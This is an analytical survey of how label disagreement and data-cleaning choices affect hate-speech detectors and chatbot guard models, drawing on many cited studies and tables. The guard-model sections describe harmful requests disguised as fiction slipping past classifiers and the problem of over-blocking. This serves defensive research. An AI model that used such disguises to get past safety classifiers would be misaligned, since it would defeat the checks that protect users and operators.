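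A stricter option is to keep only the texts on which most or all voters agree. Here is what three rules would do with six invented messages, each with five votes:

| Message | Votes for "offensive" | Majority vote | At least four agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely turnout at the vigil tonight | 0 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Somebody should sue the lot of them | 1 | harmless | harmless | deleted |
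| Do you people even read the news? | 2 | harmless | deleted | deleted |
| Back to the kids' table, councillor | 3 | offensive | deleted | deleted |
| Only a moron would vote for this | 4 | offensive | offensive | deleted |
| You are vermin and I hope you choke | 5 | offensive | offensive | offensive |

A majority label is unreliable when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of all possible voters would call a message offensive, a random panel of five labels it offensive by majority vote only 68% of the time. If 80% would, the panel labels it offensive 94% of the time.

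### Which tweets an agreement rule deletes

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built three datasets to study how agreement among annotators affects detectors. They collected 400,000 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. A random sample would have contained few difficult tweets, so they classified the collection with five versions of a model based on BERT, a 2018 language model, and chose equal numbers of tweets on which five, four and three of the versions agreed.

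Five US crowdworkers then voted on each tweet. To catch careless voters, the researchers mixed in tweets on which three expert linguists had agreed, and removed workers who got more than 30% of these wrong. The voters were unanimous on 42% of the 10,753 tweets in the final datasets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. Many of the 3–2 tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or contained a rhetorical question. The researchers concluded that the disagreement came mostly from different interpretations of the tweets, and that little of it came from poor work.

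They also estimated how people would have voted on all 400,000 tweets. From those estimates one can work out what each rule would keep, counting a tweet as offensive if most voters say so:

| Rule | Offensive tweets kept | Harmless tweets kept | Offensive share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 11.4% |
| At least four agree | 61% | 91% | 8.0% |
| All five agree | 30% | 74% | 5.0% |

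Requiring all five voters to agree deletes 70% of the offensive tweets and 26% of the harmless ones. Most harmless tweets contain nothing anyone could object to, whereas few offensive tweets are blatant enough to convince every voter. A team could collect more tweets to replace the deleted ones, but the offensive tweets that passed the same rule would be blatant too.

### Training on tweets with close votes

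Leonardelli and colleagues next trained BERT on 900 tweets from each level of agreement and on every combination of levels. Each set of 900 was half offensive and covered the three topics equally. In a second version, they replaced the labels of the 3–2 tweets with random ones. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the topics.

| Training tweets | Number | F1, majority labels | F1, random labels on 3–2 tweets |
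|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | – |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | – |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | – |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| All | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

No training combination improved when the researchers added the tweets on which moderators split 3–2. The votes on those tweets do contain information, since random labels did worse in every combination. But the best detector trained without them, and training on 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700.

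Including the disputed tweets lowered BERT's score less when the model first trained on a large older dataset of abusive tweets. It scored 0.757 when the unanimous tweets were added and 0.752 when all the tweets were added. The older dataset alone gave 0.667, and adding only the 3–2 tweets raised the score to 0.683. Without the older data, training on two topics and testing on the third gave 0.722 with all agreement levels and 0.732 with only the two higher levels.

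These averages could hide a benefit on difficult tweets, so the researchers also scored three of the detectors on each level separately:

| Training tweets | Tested on 5–0 | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 (900) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 (1,800) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 3–2 (900) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Leonardelli and colleagues take the top score in the last column as evidence that a detector doesn't need ambiguous training tweets to handle ambiguous test tweets, but the detector with that score had twice as much training data. When detectors were trained on 900 tweets each, the one trained on 3–2 tweets scored slightly higher on 3–2 tweets than the one trained on unanimous tweets (0.567 against 0.552), but much lower on the other test tweets. The obvious remaining comparison is with a detector trained on all three levels of agreement, but the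 paper does not report its score on the 3–2 tweets.

The test labels also partly explain the low scores on tweets that split a panel of five 3–2, since even a detector that always gave the public's majority answer would often disagree with the panel's majority.

### A shared task with few close votes

In a shared task, many teams build systems for the same test set. Most entries in the English part of OffensEval 2020, a shared task on offensive tweets, had an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the test contained few difficult tweets, so they had five people vote on 1,173 of them, 30% of the test set. They then scored 81 of the 85 entries at each level:

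| Vote | Share of OffensEval sample | Estimated share of the 400,000 tweets | Average F1 of 81 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 75.6% | 68.5% | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 14.7% | 19.1% | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 9.6% | 12.4% | 0.656 |

The entries' high scores depended on how common the unanimous tweets were. Still, the mix was close to the one estimated for ordinary tweets, so nobody seems to have removed the difficult items from the test. The mix did differ among offensive tweets, of which 45% were unanimous and 20% were 3–2 in the OffensEval sample, compared with estimates of 30% and 39% among the 400,000. OffensEval's builders deliberately collected extra offensive tweets, and their guidelines counted any profanity as offensive, which makes voting easier. A detector's true positive rate on this test would therefore probably overstate how much offensive material it would catch on Twitter.

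### The case for deleting hard items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, defend keeping only the agreed items. In their model, everyone agrees on an easy item, and each voter flips a coin on a hard one. With fair coins, k voters agree on a hard item by accident with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ,

which is 50% for two voters and 6.25% for five.

Suppose two people label 1,000 items, choosing at random on the hard ones, and disagree on 100. About 100 more hard items are then among the 900 they agreed on, and the model's upper limit is 125, or 13.8%, with 95% confidence. With five voters and 340 disagreements, only about 23 hard items are among the 660 agreed ones, and the upper limit is 5%. Keeping only agreed items therefore does little to remove random labels from a dataset with two votes per item.

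They also want hard items out of the test set. If 125 of 900 test labels are coin flips, two equally good systems could differ by up to 35 correct answers through luck. Arp and colleagues, writing about security, instead recommend keeping uncertain items in the test. Which advice is better depends mainly on whether votes on hard items resemble coin flips. A detector trained on the votes for the 3–2 tweets did much better than one trained on random labels, so those votes were not coin flips.

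The main experimental evidence for deletion comes from a different task. In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) asked 20 people whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. Items with at most 2 or at least 17 "yes" votes counted as easy, other items with a majority of at least 60% as hard, and the rest as very hard. They trained a linear classifier on different mixtures of these items and repeated the experiment 25 times.

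| Training items | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy, plus 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding all the hard items to the training data made the classifier 1.7 points worse on easy items and 1.1 points better on hard ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers call the loss on easy items hard case bias. At those rates, adding the hard items would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 61% of the items the classifier classifies were hard.

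They also traced how the bias arose. The classifier used two numbers for each word, one from a dictionary-like database and one from how words occur together in newspaper text. The database linked "deck", as in an observation deck, to "buy", because "deck" can also mean a packet of drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most voters saw no link. After training on such cases, the classifier gave the database less weight and missed real links that only the database could supply, such as the one between "stall" and "market". It found 42.2% of the easy related words instead of 53.3%, though its precision rose from 84% to 92.1%.

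The bias may be smaller for today's text detectors, because a modern language model can treat a strange item separately, while a model with only two features has to move its whole boundary to fit it. But Leonardelli and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained BERT on a few thousand tweets. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a theoretical result that, as the dataset grows, the worst-case bias shrinks under one training method but need not under another.

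### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Deleting texts on which moderators disagree makes sense if the disagreement comes from mistakes. But Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* that people often disagree consistently about what counts as hate speech because their experience and values differ. They cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically labelled hate speech differently from crowdworkers. In another, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Crowdsourcing sites have few such people, so a majority vote usually overrules them.

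A majority vote can also create label noise when every voter is consistent. Suppose one panel finds a phrase offensive, and a different panel, voting on another post that contains it, does not. The dataset then contains the same phrase with opposite labels.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo tested whether carelessness explains disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts with three votes each. Voters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among posts that voters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who chose the same label (0.59 and 0.57 on average). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which is hard to explain by misreading. The researchers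 had only three votes per post and no information about the voters, so they could not say whether culture or individual taste was responsible.

In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, all three voters thought the post was harmful and disagreed only over how harmful it was. A rule that requires full agreement would delete all 405, although a detector that flags both levels of harm would not need to tell them apart.

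Agreement rules do the most harm when only a few voters recognise abuse. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that coded language may be clear only to members of the group it targets. Suppose 1,000 tweets contain a coded insult that one voter in ten recognises, and five random people vote on each. On average, 590 tweets get no "offensive" votes, 328 get one, 73 get two and 9 get three or more:

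- Majority vote labels 991 of the 1,000 tweets harmless.
- Requiring four votes to agree deletes 81 tweets and labels nearly all the other 919 harmless.
- Requiring all five to agree deletes 410 tweets and labels the other 590 harmless.

The two stricter rules remove some wrong labels, but they also delete nearly every tweet with a correct label. The same problem arises with malware disguised so that most antivirus engines miss it. Only the minority votes still record the abuse, and a dataset that publishes one label per text leaves them out. Even with every vote published, it may not be possible to tell which annotators notice what, since the same paper suggests that current datasets may contain too little information to analyze their annotators thoroughly.

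Some teams delete annotators instead of texts, to remove spammers who click without reading. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods that look for annotators with unusual voting patterns. Most spammers' votes were distributed much like those of good annotators, and the spammers who could be identified reliably tended to give fixed answers. The methods therefore risked removing honest annotators with minority opinions while missing many spammers.

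### Training on individual votes

A detector trained on individual votes might do better than one trained on a single label per text, if the votes contain information that the label loses. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab with about three votes each from a pool of 18 people. They gave a BERT model a separate output for each person, trained each output on that person's votes, and took the majority of the 18 predictions. This model's F1 against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels.

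The model trained on individual votes had higher precision than the other model (59.0% against 49.5%) but caught fewer of the hateful posts (60.0% against 68.8%). The study doesn't compare the models at equal false positive rates.

The separate outputs also show where people would probably disagree. The researchers measured this by multiplying the number of "yes" predictions by the number of "no" predictions and dividing by the square of the total, which gives 0 for a unanimous set and 0.25 for an even split. The measure averaged 0.049 on the posts the model got right, 0.170 on those it got wrong and 0.199 on its false alarms. A moderation team could therefore send high-scoring posts to a human. A detector trained only on unanimous posts has no examples of disagreement to learn from.

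Newer studies disagree about how much the votes help. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed and gave each group its own output. On 13 hate speech datasets in different languages, this approach averaged a macro-F1 of 73.9, against 61.2 for models trained on the majority label.

Much of that 12.7-point gain comes from a few weak baselines. On the isiZulu dataset, the majority-label model scored 21.0 and the new one 89.7. A model that gives every isiZulu text the same label would score around 20, so the baseline probably failed to train. The voters were also unanimous on 81% of those texts, so there was little disagreement to learn from. Without isiZulu, the average gain is 8.0 points, and the median over all 13 datasets is 6.4. That is still a substantial improvement, since the tests used majority labels, which should favour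 the baseline.

The HateXplain study found no such gain. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT models and scored them against the majority label:

| Model trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each person's own votes | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

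Using the votes did not improve accuracy on disputed posts, but it made the models less confident in their mistakes, which helps a team decide which posts to send for review. The third model averages 106 people's outputs into one answer, so it may lose the minority opinions it learned. The researchers conclude that people should label the data differently, for example by using a graded scale of harm.

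Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, found that large language models are also often overconfident on offensive texts with low annotator agreement, and that using such texts in training improved both accuracy and the match with human judgement. Neither Belay and colleagues nor Muhumuza and colleagues compared training on the votes with deleting the disputed texts.

### Filtering after the vote

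Noise filters can delete disputed texts that the dataset's builders kept. According to *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024), models trained on one label per text have low confidence on texts with high disagreement, and earlier work treated low confidence as a sign of a wrong label.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, also filtered training data, but to reduce bias. Toxicity detectors wrongly flag many harmless tweets that contain swear words, name a minority or use African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. The researchers hoped that removing tweets with obvious surface patterns would weaken the association between these features and toxicity. They cut the training part of an 86,000-tweet dataset to a third of its size in several ways, using the data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues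 and an algorithm called AFLite, which deletes items that simple classifiers predict correctly. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each version.

Most of these filters delete easy items. The version that keeps the easiest third instead deletes the harder two thirds, so it resembles a noise filter that removes a very large share of the data. In the table, "ambiguous" means the model's probability for the label fluctuated during training, whether or not people disagreed. The last three columns give the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged.

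| Training data | Accuracy | African American English | Minority identity words | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.2% | 16.8% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Easiest third | 94.0% | 19.5% | 5.9% | 60.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 94.3% | 16.0% | 7.4% | 64.4% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 13.7% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| AFLite third | 93.9% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 68.0% |

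Accuracy barely changed in any version, but deleting the harder two thirds raised false alarms on African American English by almost three points. The dialect result varied a lot between the three training runs, so it is weak evidence alone, but a second test supports it. On tweets whose authors had stated their race, the model trained on the easiest third flagged 16.3% of tweets by Black authors, while the model trained on the random third flagged 13.2%. For white authors, the rates were 8.5% and 8.3%.

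One likely reason is that the labels on the easiest tweets follow the surface pattern. The correlation between African American English and a "toxic" label was 0.41 in the full data, 0.53 in the easiest third and 0.29 in the hardest third. Harmless tweets in the dialect went against the pattern, so a filter for hard items tended to remove them. But removing hard tweets lowered false alarms on identity words and swear words.

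No filter helped much with slurs, including those that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The test set had 553 tweets with such words, but judging by the published rates, only 14 were labeled "harmless". The model trained on all the data flagged 12 of those 14, and every filtered version flagged 11 or 12. Fourteen tweets are too few to show whether deletion matters for reclaimed words. The filters also failed to improve detection on 3,000 sentences, 300 of them toxic, where the insults contained almost no swear words.

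Zhou and colleagues reduced false alarms on African American English more by changing labels than any filter did. They took tweets in the dialect that were labeled toxic and had the language model GPT-3 rewrite them in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. False alarms on the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. The researchers warn against using this method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. The F1 score dropped from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels, so some of the tweets counted as new errors may be ones the annotators had wrongly called toxic.

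## Cleaning data for classifiers that screen language-model conversations

Companies that run chatbots often use a second, smaller model, called a guard model or guardrail, to read each conversation and flag harmful ones. An input guard scores the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, and an output guard scores the answer, sometimes while the chatbot is still writing it. The application blocks a flagged conversation, logs it, or passes it to a person or a stronger model.

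A guard has to judge what someone wants to do with an answer, which the words alone may not show. A fire investigator and an arsonist may both ask about accelerants. A guard can therefore miss a harmful request disguised as, for example, part of a story, or block a harmless request that sounds dangerous, which developers call over-blocking. Both kinds of request look mislabelled to a noise filter, because the disguised request resembles ordinary fiction and the investigator's question resembles the arsonist's.

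Over-blocking matters because nearly all prompts are harmless. The smaller version of the open guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The share of false alarms in real use would probably be lower, because benchmarks contain harder prompts than ordinary traffic does.

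Large services need far lower false-alarm rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. They raised the refusal rate on its Claude service by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the newer system's first classifier can raise more false alarms because a stronger one checks what it flags.

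### Where the labels come from

Some developers pay people to label conversations. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had 12 annotators label 34,248 prompts and prompt–answer pairs, with at least three labels for each. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They labelled whole conversations, so if a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the conversation counts as unsafe even though the answer is safe. This is a problem for output guards, so Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the answers in unsafe conversations were safe.

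The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples, most of them labelled by a vote of several Qwen models and the rest by people. The vote reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels.

A third method is to have a language model write the examples, so that each comes with a label. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and ask a model without refusal training to write examples of each. The label is wrong if the model doesn't follow the instruction. For instance, it may refuse to write a harmful answer, which leaves a refusal labelled "harmful". They use another language model to filter out such refusals. This filter is unlikely to remove hard cases, because it looks for one specific failure that is easy to recognise.

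Public safety datasets may contain few hard cases even before anyone cleans them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier that only counts words could predict the labels in public datasets. A safety classifier can therefore score well on such data by learning which words sound dangerous. To prevent this, the researchers built six new datasets from pairs of texts that are identical except for the part that decides the label.

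### Correcting labels in public datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for cleaning this kind of data in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. They used their four-step tool to audit 11 sets of labels. Seven came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with separate labels for toxicity, threats, insults and so on. The other four came from conversations with language models.

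1. A neural network turns each text into an embedding.
2. The tool counts how often neighbouring texts carry the same label, and estimates from this how many labels in each class are wrong.
3. It flags that number of items in each class, starting with those whose labels fit their neighbours' labels worst.
4. It changes the flagged labels and keeps the items.

The estimated share of wrong labels averaged 6.16% across the eleven datasets and ranged from 2.2% to 15.1%. Anthropic's Harmless dataset had the highest share, partly because of how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The dataset records which of two conversations a person found less harmful. Zhu and colleagues labelled that one harmless and the other harmful, although both might be harmful. Anthropic's Red-Team dataset had the second-highest share, and there they gave single exchanges the label of the whole conversation. The other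 nine datasets averaged 4.5%.

Zhu and colleagues then trained BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the original and the corrected labels. They tested both versions on items whose original and corrected labels agreed. Correction raised the score of both models on all 11 datasets. These are some of the results for BERT, with F1 for comments and accuracy for conversations:

| Dataset | Labels changed | Trained on original labels | Trained on corrected labels |
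|---|---|---|---|
| Comments: toxicity | 4.8% | 72.52% | 74.28% |
| Comments: identity attacks | 5.7% | 55.35% | 64.76% |
| Comments: threats | 4.0% | 37.62% | 50.95% |
| Conversations: BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.64% | 92.05% |
| Conversations: SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.22% | 91.28% |
| Conversations: Red-Team | 12.4% | 82.12% | 82.88% |
| Conversations: Harmless | 15.1% | 48.01% | 63.16% |

The conversation datasets are closest to what a guard model sees, and in three of the four the gain is about a point or less. The Harmless labels were nearly random to begin with. Testing each model on its own version of the labels would have made the gains look larger. On BeaverTails, accuracy rose from 88.44% to 92.14% that way, but most of the 3.7-point gain came from correcting the test labels.

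Zhu and colleagues also had people check 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones. The reviewers found that 415 of the flagged comments had wrong labels, so changing all 1,000 would have fixed 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong. Most changes were from harmless to toxic, and the reviewers agreed with only 38% of those, compared with 75% of the changes from toxic to harmless. Giving a hard case a false label may do more harm than deleting it.

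The reviewers also found 189 wrong labels among the unflagged comments. If the sample is representative, about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong by the reviewers' standard, and the tool flags only about a tenth of them. The reviewers may have used a different threshold for toxicity, since Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if 30% of the original raters did.

Even so, training on the corrected labels raised F1 on the 2,000 checked comments from 47.3% to 53.9% for BERT and from 41.3% to 55.2% for GPT-2. The gain may have come from the retrained models flagging more comments, since nine in ten corrections changed "harmless" to "toxic". A model that rarely flags anything can gain F1 just by flagging more. Zhu and colleagues report F1 and accuracy but not PR AUC, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from better ranking.

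Labels taken from neighbours also become unreliable when the neighbours' own labels are wrong. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) tested the same tool on a dataset with 40% to 78% wrong labels and found that it performed poorly, possibly because it spread wrong labels from one item to the next. Few guard datasets have that many wrong labels overall, but the labels for one kind of disguised request could be wrong that often.

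### Deleting the prompts with the highest loss

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues tested deletion at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). They wanted a guard small enough to run quickly and chose a 300-million-parameter model after finding that a much larger one was no better.

Their filter deletes prompts that still have a high loss after training. Normally the losses tail off smoothly, which leaves no obvious place to cut. Ilin and colleagues therefore trained the model to minimize

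J = L − H,

where L is the usual loss and H is the entropy of the losses in a batch, a measure of how spread out they are. On the training data of WildGuard, a public dataset of prompts and answers, this separated the losses into three groups. They took the first two to be the ordinary harmless and harmful prompts and deleted the third, which had the highest losses. A disguised request with a correct label could easily be in that third group. Ilin and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted prompts had wrong labels.

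They trained the guard on the original and the cleaned data and tested it on four sets of prompts:

| Test set | F1, original data | F1, cleaned data | PR AUC, original data | PR AUC, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

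F1 rose on every test set, while PR AUC fell slightly on two. This can happen because F1 depends on one threshold and PR AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Here is an invented example with four harmful and six harmless prompts and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Scores of harmful prompts | Highest scores of harmless prompts | F1 at 0.5 | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 0.60, 0.48, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
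| After cleaning | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Before cleaning, the guard ranks the prompts almost perfectly, but only one harmful prompt scores above the threshold. After cleaning, three harmful prompts and one harmless prompt do. F1 nearly doubles, although the ranking is worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would give the original guard an F1 of 0.89, while no threshold would take the guard trained on cleaned data above 0.80.

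The HarmBench row suggests that something similar happened in the real experiment. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so PR AUC is always 1 and F1 depends only on how many prompts the guard flags. The rise in F1 from 0.846 to 0.988 means that the share flagged rose from 73% to 98%. The guard trained on cleaned data evidently flags more readily, which probably also explains part of the F1 gain on the other sets. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to a chatbot, lowering the threshold might have produced much of the gain without any cleaning.

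The cleaning can still be useful. On WildGuard, the ranking clearly improved as well, and the two drops in PR AUC are under 0.01, small enough to be due to chance. But a team that sets its threshold by a limit on false alarms should give PR AUC more weight than F1.

### Generating hard examples

Ilin and colleagues next tried to add difficult prompts to the training data. They trained the small guard on three combined datasets and ranked the training prompts by loss. They dropped the top 20% as likely outliers and kept the remaining prompts with above-average loss, which they call hard but learnable. They trained a larger language model on these prompts, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the guard on the result.

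They acknowledge that the 20% is a rule of thumb. Zhu and colleagues estimated that an average of 6% of labels were wrong in other datasets. At that rate, at least 70% of the dropped prompts would have had correct labels, presumably including some of the disguised requests that are hardest for a guard to classify.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | PR AUC before | PR AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
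| OpenAI Moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

On ToxicChat, the guard's ranking was better but its F1 was much lower, the reverse of the cleaning experiment. A team that looked only at F1 would have rejected it, though it was probably better with a reset threshold.

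Ilin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for writing prompts on which the guard had a high loss. The larger model soon began to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, because a prompt with the wrong label also produces a high loss. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.470 and PR AUC to 0.694. Like filtering by loss, rewarding high loss fails to separate hard prompts from mislabeled ones.

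### A class for borderline prompts

Some developers keep ambiguous items and give them a separate label. *AEGIS* (2024), the predecessor of AEGIS2.0, let annotators label unclear prompts "Needs Caution" instead of unsafe. The company that uses the guard can then decide whether to block such prompts. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), NVIDIA trained a "permissive" guard that treats these items as safe and "defensive" guards that treat them as unsafe. The tests always counted these items as unsafe, so the permissive guard was marked wrong when it followed its own policy.

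The Qwen team had too few borderline examples from people, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked every item the models disagreed on as "controversial". It repeated the process with the halves swapped. The team kept these items in the training set, whereas most malware datasets drop files with conflicting verdicts.

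In use, strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen team compared a version of its guard that has this class with one that doesn't. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, and the averages follow from the published scores:

| Test set | No "controversial" class | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
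| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuard | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The new class brings large gains on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, whose labels are permissive, and a smaller one on Aegis, whose labels are strict, but only when the better mode is picked for each test set. In a single mode throughout, the guard does slightly worse than the version without the class. The team's headline averages use the better mode for each test set. Its largest guard averages 90.0 that way but about 86 in either mode alone, while PolyGuard, a rival model, averages 87.0.

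A company that knows how strict it wants to be has good reason to choose a mode. The results support keeping borderline items to serve different policies. They are weaker evidence that training on such items makes a guard better at judging hard prompts, though on chatbot answers strict mode beat the version without the borderline class by about one point on average.

The class also misses some hard cases. Two models that lean in different directions will disagree about a prompt near the boundary, but a well-disguised request may fool both. *BingoGuard* (2025) instead trains its guard to grade severity, using 2,600 examples. Its training set has little data for some harms. Only 12 of its 35,575 examples for classifying prompts concern intellectual property.

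### Voting filters

Many developers now clean safety data by asking language models to label it again. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, did this at Ant Group with 1.92 million examples from public and other sources. A language model called GLM-5.1 labelled each example. If its label matched the original, the example stayed. If not, the model judged the example three more times:

| Result of the three extra judgements | What happened to the example |
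|---|---|
| Split 2–1 | Kept as "borderline" |
| Unanimous, and an expert confirmed the new label | Kept with the new label |
| Unanimous, and an expert rejected the new label | Deleted |

Deleting the examples in the last row could remove exactly the cases that a guard needs. If the expert rejected the change because the original label was right, the example is a hard case that a strong model gets wrong every time, and whose label the expert has just checked. Some of the rejected examples may have been faulty in other ways, so deleting those could be right.

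This cleaning stage kept 58% of the data, and a later balancing step reduced it to 811,897 examples, of which 5.5% are borderline. Liu and colleagues then looked for hard cases among the remaining examples. They ran their trained guard three times on its training examples and trained it further on those it got wrong every time, which gave extra weight to items that a small-loss filter would delete. The finished guard averaged an F1 of 0.886 on prompts, compared with 0.852 for Qwen3Guard's largest version. Liu and colleagues planned to compare seven versions of their training, but all seven start from the cleaned data, so the comparisons can't measure how the deletions affected the guard.

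Ilin and colleagues describe a voting filter with a similar risk. Several language models judge each prompt, and the filter deletes it if they confidently disagree with its label. A second rule, as written, deletes any prompt labelled unsafe that the judges do not recognise as unsafe. A harmful request disguised well enough to fool the judges would be missing from the guard model's training data. Agreement among the judges is weak evidence that a deletion is correct, since language models are often overconfident on texts that people disagree about.

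*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and had three models label every conversation. It accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and on the kind of harm, which settled 20,133 items. It sent the rest to human annotators, along with definitions and examples. This costs more than deleting the disputed items, but it keeps them in the data. It can't catch a disguised request that fools all three models.

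Relabelling by a stronger model can help a little on average. The Qwen team had a larger model correct the labels in its training data and reports average F1 gains on prompts of 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode. Nearly all of the strict-mode gain came from ToxicChat, and scores on the other six test sets changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 points.

### Harmless near-misses

Developers also try to reduce over-blocking by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen team pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, so that the guard does not treat a phrase like "how to make" as a sign of danger. HaloGuard's developers go further by having a model write harmless prompts that match the topic and vocabulary of each of 2,416 narrow kinds of harmful request. These harmless prompts make up 47.9% of their 1.26 million training examples, compared with 35.0% for harmful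 prompts.

The pipeline filters out mislabelled near-misses, which are prompts labelled harmless that are really harmful requests moved into fiction or the past. Keeping them in the harmless class would train the guard to accept disguised harmful requests. The developers also deduplicate before release, which could undo the pairing if the similarity cut-off were too loose.

XSTest is a public test for over-blocking that measures how often a model wrongly rejects harmless prompts containing risky-sounding words. The Qwen team uses it to score its guard on chatbot answers, where F1 was 93.7 in loose mode and 91.6 in strict mode. HarmBench can't detect over-blocking, because a guard that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. An average F1 that includes HarmBench therefore partly rewards a guard for flagging too much.

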